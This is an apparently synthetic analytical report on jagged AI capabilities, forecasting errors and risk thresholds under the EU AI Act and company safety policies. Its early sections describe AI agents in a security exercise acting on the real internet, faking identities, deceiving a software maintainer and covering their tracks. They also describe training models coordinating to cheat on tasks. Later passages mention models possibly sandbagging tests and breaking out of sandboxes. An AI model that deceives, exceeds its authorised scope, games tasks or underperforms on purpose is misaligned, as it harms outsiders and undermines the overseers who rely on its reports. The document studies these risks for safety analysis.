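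An agent that attacks a company during a test might lack the common sense to realise that the company is real, or that the test's rules don't allow it to attack outsiders. It might also recognise both facts and continue because its training rewarded high scores. Greater understanding could correct the first problem but might not help with the second. CSIS treats the incident as misalignment, meaning that the agents did not behave as their developers intended.

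A similar incident at AISI later that month shows how hard the two are to separate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

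In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. These actions are hard to explain as ignorance of how people would react, but AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that they were real, or how far it believed they were part of a fictional test.

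The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. However, agents also acted this way in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task. These incidents show that strong skill and bad decisions can occur together, but they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

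### Whether valleys keep people in control

Morris and colleagues also give the opposite argument, that a very jagged system is less likely to escape human control than a smooth one with similar strengths. The jagged system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complicated plan across several fields, so it still depends on people. Its weaknesses may also lead people to supervise it more closely.

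The calculation at the start of this section supports part of that argument, since the jagged system was much less likely to complete the plan alone. The laboratory trial also supports it, because even people with access to several leading models rarely completed the core sequence. A model without a body would need someone to do the physical work, and that person could refuse, make a mistake or alert the authorities.

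Weaknesses elsewhere offer much less protection when a harmful plan requires only the system's strongest abilities. Someone can carry out a cyberattack entirely online, and the 32-step simulation required no physical work, so a model that cannot read a clock or make coffee could still complete it. Morris and colleagues expect complex catastrophic actions to require several abilities together, including reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field, but current models may combine these while remaining poor at many other things.

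People also may not stop a system that needs their help to cause harm. They may want to cause harm themselves, or they may not know what they are helping with. In the AISI incident, the agent needed a person's approval for its code and tried to get it by deceiving him. He refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

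Supervisors have to notice a problem before they can prevent it. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had an early warning weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI discovered this after it had caused an outage, then fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the attack.

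A weakness in an AI system is most reassuring when the harmful plan depends on the missing ability, the attacker has no one who can supply it, and developers are unlikely to fix the weakness soon. The last condition is hard to rely on. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower simulation, but by May a newer version of the same model could.

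## Expert forecasts compared with measured abilities

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's scores on tests, including tests of virology and hacking, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Forecasts are the most direct check on whether informed people misjudge a system's strongest abilities, because forecasters commit to a number before anyone knows the result.

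### When AI would match expert virologists

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

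The experts knew the field well. Of the 46, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But AI was already strong in virology before o3 was released. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the test. Someone who knew that would probably not have predicted that AI would need five more years to match the best team.

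The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team in early 2026. Suppose one person held both views and gave the match a probability of q. The overall risk must be at least q times the higher figure:

0.3% ≥ q × 1.5%, so q ≤ 20%

That person gave AI at most a one-in-five chance of a result it was about to achieve. The two medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide to what the group believed.

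The result does not show that the true risk was 1.5%, because an early match would also have suggested that AI was improving faster than expected. That figure therefore includes whatever else the experts thought AI might be able to do by 2028. Their estimates also depended on safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

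### Mathematics, coding and longer tasks

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four results all reflect rapid progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence of bad judgement than four unrelated surprises would be.

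In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, matching the forecast for 2030.

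That score came from a single set of problems. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. If so, a model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more in a set that size about 5% of the time. The institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher even if scores on later sets are lower.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their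 AI Timelines*. The survey closed three days later, so some participants could have seen the result before they answered.

The forecast of 3.4 hours was low even without that result. AISI calculated from METR's earlier data that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours in late April to about 6 hours by the end of December. The forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months. The gap is wider for 8-hour tasks, which the earlier trend would reach in early 2027, while the median superforecaster predicted 2028 and the median expert 2030.

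In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, partly, the institute notes, because many questions were about things that change slowly. There was also reason to doubt the trend in time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But the rise from 1.5 hours to 3 came after models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range.

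Recent models have probably already exceeded the year-end forecast. If the press report that they can do a person's week of work means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, their 80% horizon would be about 4 hours, assuming their success rate falls with task length as gradually as METR found for Claude Opus 4.6. METR has since changed its set of tasks, so a new figure may not be directly comparable with the one the panel had in mind.

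The same thing happened with hacking. In its first trends report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

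AISI says its curves are not forecasts, but anyone who used them as forecasts would have underestimated the next models. The tests can't show by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

### A survey that came out roughly right

In a survey about AI in 2025, 421 people made much better forecasts. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unusually ready to believe in fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

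| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

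The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3's high score, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median fell between the two.

The largest forecasting error on a benchmark was 20 percentage points, for hacking. Epoch AI suggests, based on the reasons a few dozen participants gave, that some ignored the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, a mistake about companies' behaviour that doesn't show how capable those participants thought the models were.

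Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Epoch AI concludes that participants had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, and links this to the institute's virology study. But OpenAI assigns the risk level itself, and the virology study compared forecasts with test scores. Neither the risk level nor the study measured how much better people did with AI's help.

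The forecasts of AI's wider effects were wrong in both directions. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly twice the forecast of $16 billion. Participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### The laboratory trial

While the 2025 laboratory trial with novices was running, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median predictions with the results:

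| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

If the 27% forecast had been right, about 21 of the 77 novices with AI would have completed the tasks, but only four did. Most of the error came from underestimating how hard the work is for beginners, with or without AI. The trial was too small to rule out the relative benefit from AI that the forecasts implied.

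The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates but implied the smallest relative benefit, close to the trial's combined estimate of 1.3. The virologists may have forgotten how difficult the basic techniques are for someone who has never used them. Because there were only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could also be due to chance.

Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, but in the 2022 tournament they had predicted AI's test scores less accurately than experts did. A habit of giving low numbers would explain both results, because low forecasts are more accurate when the true figure is low than when progress is fast. But it cannot explain everything. In the same tournament, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, while the actual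 figure was 0.01 million.

The forecasters had also put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. They gave this estimate after o3 had matched the top virology team, which an earlier group of forecasters had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The later group were mostly different kinds of specialists answering a slightly broader question, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people change their estimates less than they say they would. When 65 of the later group answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

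The forecasters now expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Those forecasts may be too low because they start from the results of mid-2025 models, and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices.

### Three explanations

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster misjudges how capable current models are in their strongest areas, misjudges the speed of change, or treats a benchmark as if it were the real task. The virology forecasts are the best evidence of the first mistake, since models had outperformed the median virologist well before o3. An assessor can correct this mistake quickly by testing existing models.

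Ignorance of current abilities cannot explain the hacking forecasts for 2025, because the survey told participants the current score. Participants who were trying to predict ability misjudged how fast it would improve. Even very good forecasters make this mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, made new forecasts in January 2026. Within weeks, she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her software engineering forecasts "already feel much too conservative".

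METR was similarly surprised in November 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace (range 1.3 to 3 times). The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Outsiders cannot check the finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the underlying index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement.

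That warning is about the third explanation, and the same issue underlies a disagreement over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Zvi thinks the acceleration at Anthropic puts the world several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, relying on OpenAI and Google data about real research, thinks the scenario greatly overestimates what AI can do. Both could be right about their own evidence, since Zvi is looking at benchmark scores and Naam at everyday work. Forecasts of practical benefit were also too high in METR's 2025 trial with programmers.

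In biology, forecasters underestimated the test score and overestimated the practical result. These errors can cancel out. Suppose someone thinks a model gives good advice 30% of the time and that novices can turn 50% of the good advice into finished work, so they expect 15% of attempts to succeed. If the true figures are 60% and 25%, the actual success rate is also 15%. If they then learn the model's true score but keep their old belief about novices, their estimate rises to 30%, twice the correct figure. A surprising benchmark result can therefore make an estimate of danger less accurate unless someone also measures what people can do with the model.

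### Underestimates come to light first

Published comparisons probably make forecasters look more prone to underestimating AI progress than they are. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain score in 2030, a system that reaches it earlier shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030 has passed. Even if half of such forecasts were too low and half too high, every error found before the deadline would be an underestimate.

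The virology study asked about 13 possible AI capabilities. The institute announced that models had reached one and probably another, which leaves 11 that could still take longer than expected. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute ran the comparison because the experts' risk estimates depended on the outcome. It did not choose the virology test simply because models had done well on it.

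Summaries can add to the bias, since a surprise makes a better headline than an accurate forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that a blog post by the institute about another survey left out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment works with superforecasters, so it has an interest in how people see their record.

The AI Digest survey is less prone to this problem because all its benchmark questions had the same deadline, and its published results include forecasts that were too high, too low and nearly exact. Its largest benchmark error was still an underestimate of hacking ability.

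## How laws and company safety rules classify uneven systems

The European Union decides which AI models need the strictest safeguards mainly by how much computing went into their training. OpenAI and Anthropic set capability thresholds, which are levels of a particular hazardous ability at which a model needs extra protection. Morris and colleagues propose tracking a model's general level and its strongest abilities together. Uneven abilities cause problems for these methods. A limit based on computing can miss a small model that is very good at one dangerous task, and a list of hazards covers only those that someone has thought of.

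### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose a "systemic risk". The definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, ties this risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The risk must significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to areas such as public health, security and fundamental rights.

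High-impact capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold should capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time.

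A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. Training one with 200 million parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes a ten-thousandth as much. Developers can do this calculation before training starts, but they can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and the tests may miss its best performance.

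Compute is a poor guide to what specialised models can do. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reportedly describes small biology models that outperform far larger ones, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a similar result. In a test of designing DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, Astra's designs beat those of Ledidi, a free specialised method, in only 11% of cases. OpenAI is retiring this test because the designs were scored by other computer models and not checked in a laboratory. On another task, predicting how well variants of a virus's shell would package genetic material, Astra scored 0.53 and a simple baseline using a specialised protein model scored 0.29. Specialised tools can therefore beat a leading general model at some biological tasks but not others, and neither task measures the ability to cause harm.

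A dangerous biology model could fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. The 200-million-parameter model above used about 80 times too little training compute to qualify, and a model that generates only DNA sequences doesn't qualify at any size. According to RGPD's *Article 51*, a copy of the legal text, the Commission can also classify a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but this power covers only general-purpose models.

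The best defence of the threshold is that it is only a first filter. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that a company can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not present one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 general-purpose models are dangerous, and 18 of those 20 are among the 40 models above the threshold. Testing those 40 would find most of the dangerous models with 4% of the effort of testing all 1,000. Finding the other two would require testing the remaining 960 or having a reason to suspect those two.

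Errors are harder to correct when a dangerous model falls below the threshold than when a harmless one falls above it. A company whose harmless model is above the threshold has a good reason to come forward, but the maker of a dangerous model below it does not, so the Commission or its panel would have to notice the problem.

A model's high overall capability can also make it seem more dangerous than it is. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi describes the model as close to the stronger Claude Fable 5 on many practical tasks but weaker at hacking and biology, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Developers can therefore reduce a model's dangerous capabilities without reducing its other capabilities as much, and the amount of compute used in training would not show this difference.

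### One model, several levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level in each of three areas. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and another for AI research. The September classifications below come from the system cards, or safety reports, that the two companies publish with their models. The November ones are from OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

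| Model | Hacking | Biology and chemistry | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Critical | High | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | No level given | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Below threshold |

A single overall rating would hide these differences, as well as changes in opposite directions. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in AI research even though, by thezvi's account, results on the tests for High in biology had slipped slightly. He worries that the models may recognise tests and deliberately do badly on them.

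Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an AI system can reach Critical in hacking in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

To test this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw it succeed against browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases but never against a fully hardened target.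 It is a matter of judgement whether this amounts to "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI chose the higher level.

Biology shows that a model can be uneven within one area too. OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat:

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold, based on experts |
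|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four tests for High, one of them only when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution. If the rule had required a pass on all four tests, Astra would have been classified below High with the same scores. Astra also missed the threshold on all four current tests for Critical, but OpenAI says those thresholds are preliminary and difficult to set.

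### When a weakness keeps a model below the line

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1, which concerns known weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic applied CB-1 because the model was broadly as capable as earlier models already classed that way. It decided against CB-2 because it concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise did not notice.

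These weaknesses would hold back a novice more than a specialist, who could supply the ideas and catch the errors, so how much they should count depends on which users the threshold covers. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires one that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but if a team were strong where a jagged model was weak, the model could meet the old description and not the new one. OpenAI's Critical level for biology still includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat.

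Anthropic did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress in AI research. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. The company would expect at least 85% from a model that could replace its research staff.

This is compatible with METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, because Anthropic's threshold counts only the part of the acceleration that AI causes. If extra staff and computing alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.4, AI's contribution to a doubling would be a factor of 2 / 1.4, or about 1.43. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. The threshold depends on that figure,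 so it is difficult to apply even for people with access to all the data.

### Overall ability comes back in

Companies with separate thresholds still use overall ability to decide how much to test. In October 2026, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, after checking its chemical and biological abilities with automated tests only. Stronger models had not reached the CB-2 threshold, so Anthropic reasoned that Haiku had not either. But Haiku beat two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

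Haiku struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic's conclusion is probably correct. The same reasoning could fail for a small model with a greater strength of this kind, particularly if the automated tests didn't cover it.

Separate thresholds let a company restrict the dangerous uses of a model and leave the rest open. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2. If the software around Fable blocks a high-risk hacking request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with looser limits in these two areas.

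Company thresholds can also cover specialised models. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws. But each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

### Watching the floor and the peaks

Morris and colleagues point out that companies' safety rules concentrate on detecting peaks in a few hazardous abilities. They suggest also tracking the floor and treating a rise in it as an early warning. They argue that specialised abilities develop more easily in a more capable general system, and that a system without serious gaps is more likely to manage a complex attack. They would also track which peaks are growing fastest, so that banks and power companies, for example, could strengthen their defences before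 hacking tools improve.

The result depends on how we define the floor. Suppose it is the model's lowest score, and the model is two standard deviations below the human average at reading clocks and one above at hacking. If its hacking rises to three above average, the floor does not move and there is no warning. If its developer fixes the clock reading instead, the floor rises and triggers a warning, although the model has become no better at hacking. Defining the floor as the level that a model exceeds on 90% of a broad set of tasks would make it depend less on one odd weakness.

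A warning that accompanies almost every release would not help either. Suppose the floor rises in 19 of 20 new models, and a dangerous new peak follows two of those rises. The chance of a dangerous peak after a rise is 2 in 19, or 10.5%, compared with 10% for any new model. The warning would be useful only if the size of the rise predicted the danger.

Morris and colleagues leave the link between their measures and real risks to future research. One way to test it would be to give successive models from several developers the same broad set of tasks and the same hazard tests, then fit a formula such as

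next peak = a + b × current peak + c × current floor + d × current average

The proposal would gain support if c were clearly positive and the formula predicted later models better than one without the floor. The formula needs the other two terms because a peak's past growth and a rising average already give some warning. Researchers would need many models to separate the three effects, since a model's floor, average and peaks usually rise together.

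Claude Opus 5 shows why a system's strongest areas would still need their own tests. Its general capability was close to Fable 5's, but Anthropic's training choices had left it weaker in two hazardous areas. Specialised biology models are an even harder case. Morris and colleagues expect models that do badly at some tasks to have little effect on society, even if they are strong at others, but an expert could use a biology model for the single task it does well.

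### Hazards that nobody listed

Tracking known peaks cannot reveal a dangerous ability that nobody tests for. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is very persuasive but poor at getting facts right, which none of OpenAI's three areas would cover. Anthropic does test how well its models can run a simulated covert influence campaign, but its summary for Opus 5.5 mentions no threshold for this. The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, to cover harm to society in general, but someone still has to discover the ability that could cause that harm.

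If testers picked 100 skills at random from the European catalogue of about 14,000, they would have a 0.7% chance of including any particular one. They have to rely on judgement about where to look, so they may miss a peak in ability that nobody expects.

Developers have teams that look beyond the listed thresholds. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* says the group's task is to understand the full extent of the company's current models and anticipate what comes next. Outside organisations also test models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. But many outside testers specialise. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for biology and Irregular tested it for hacking. Their tests gave OpenAI better evidence on listed hazards but did little to reveal others.

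A company can also act on a danger that its formal rules do not cover. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, according to *Section 1* of an online summary of the model's system card. According to *Section 2*, the policy had recently begun to rely less on fixed thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This gives Anthropic room to respond to an unexpectedly strong ability, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken its own rules.
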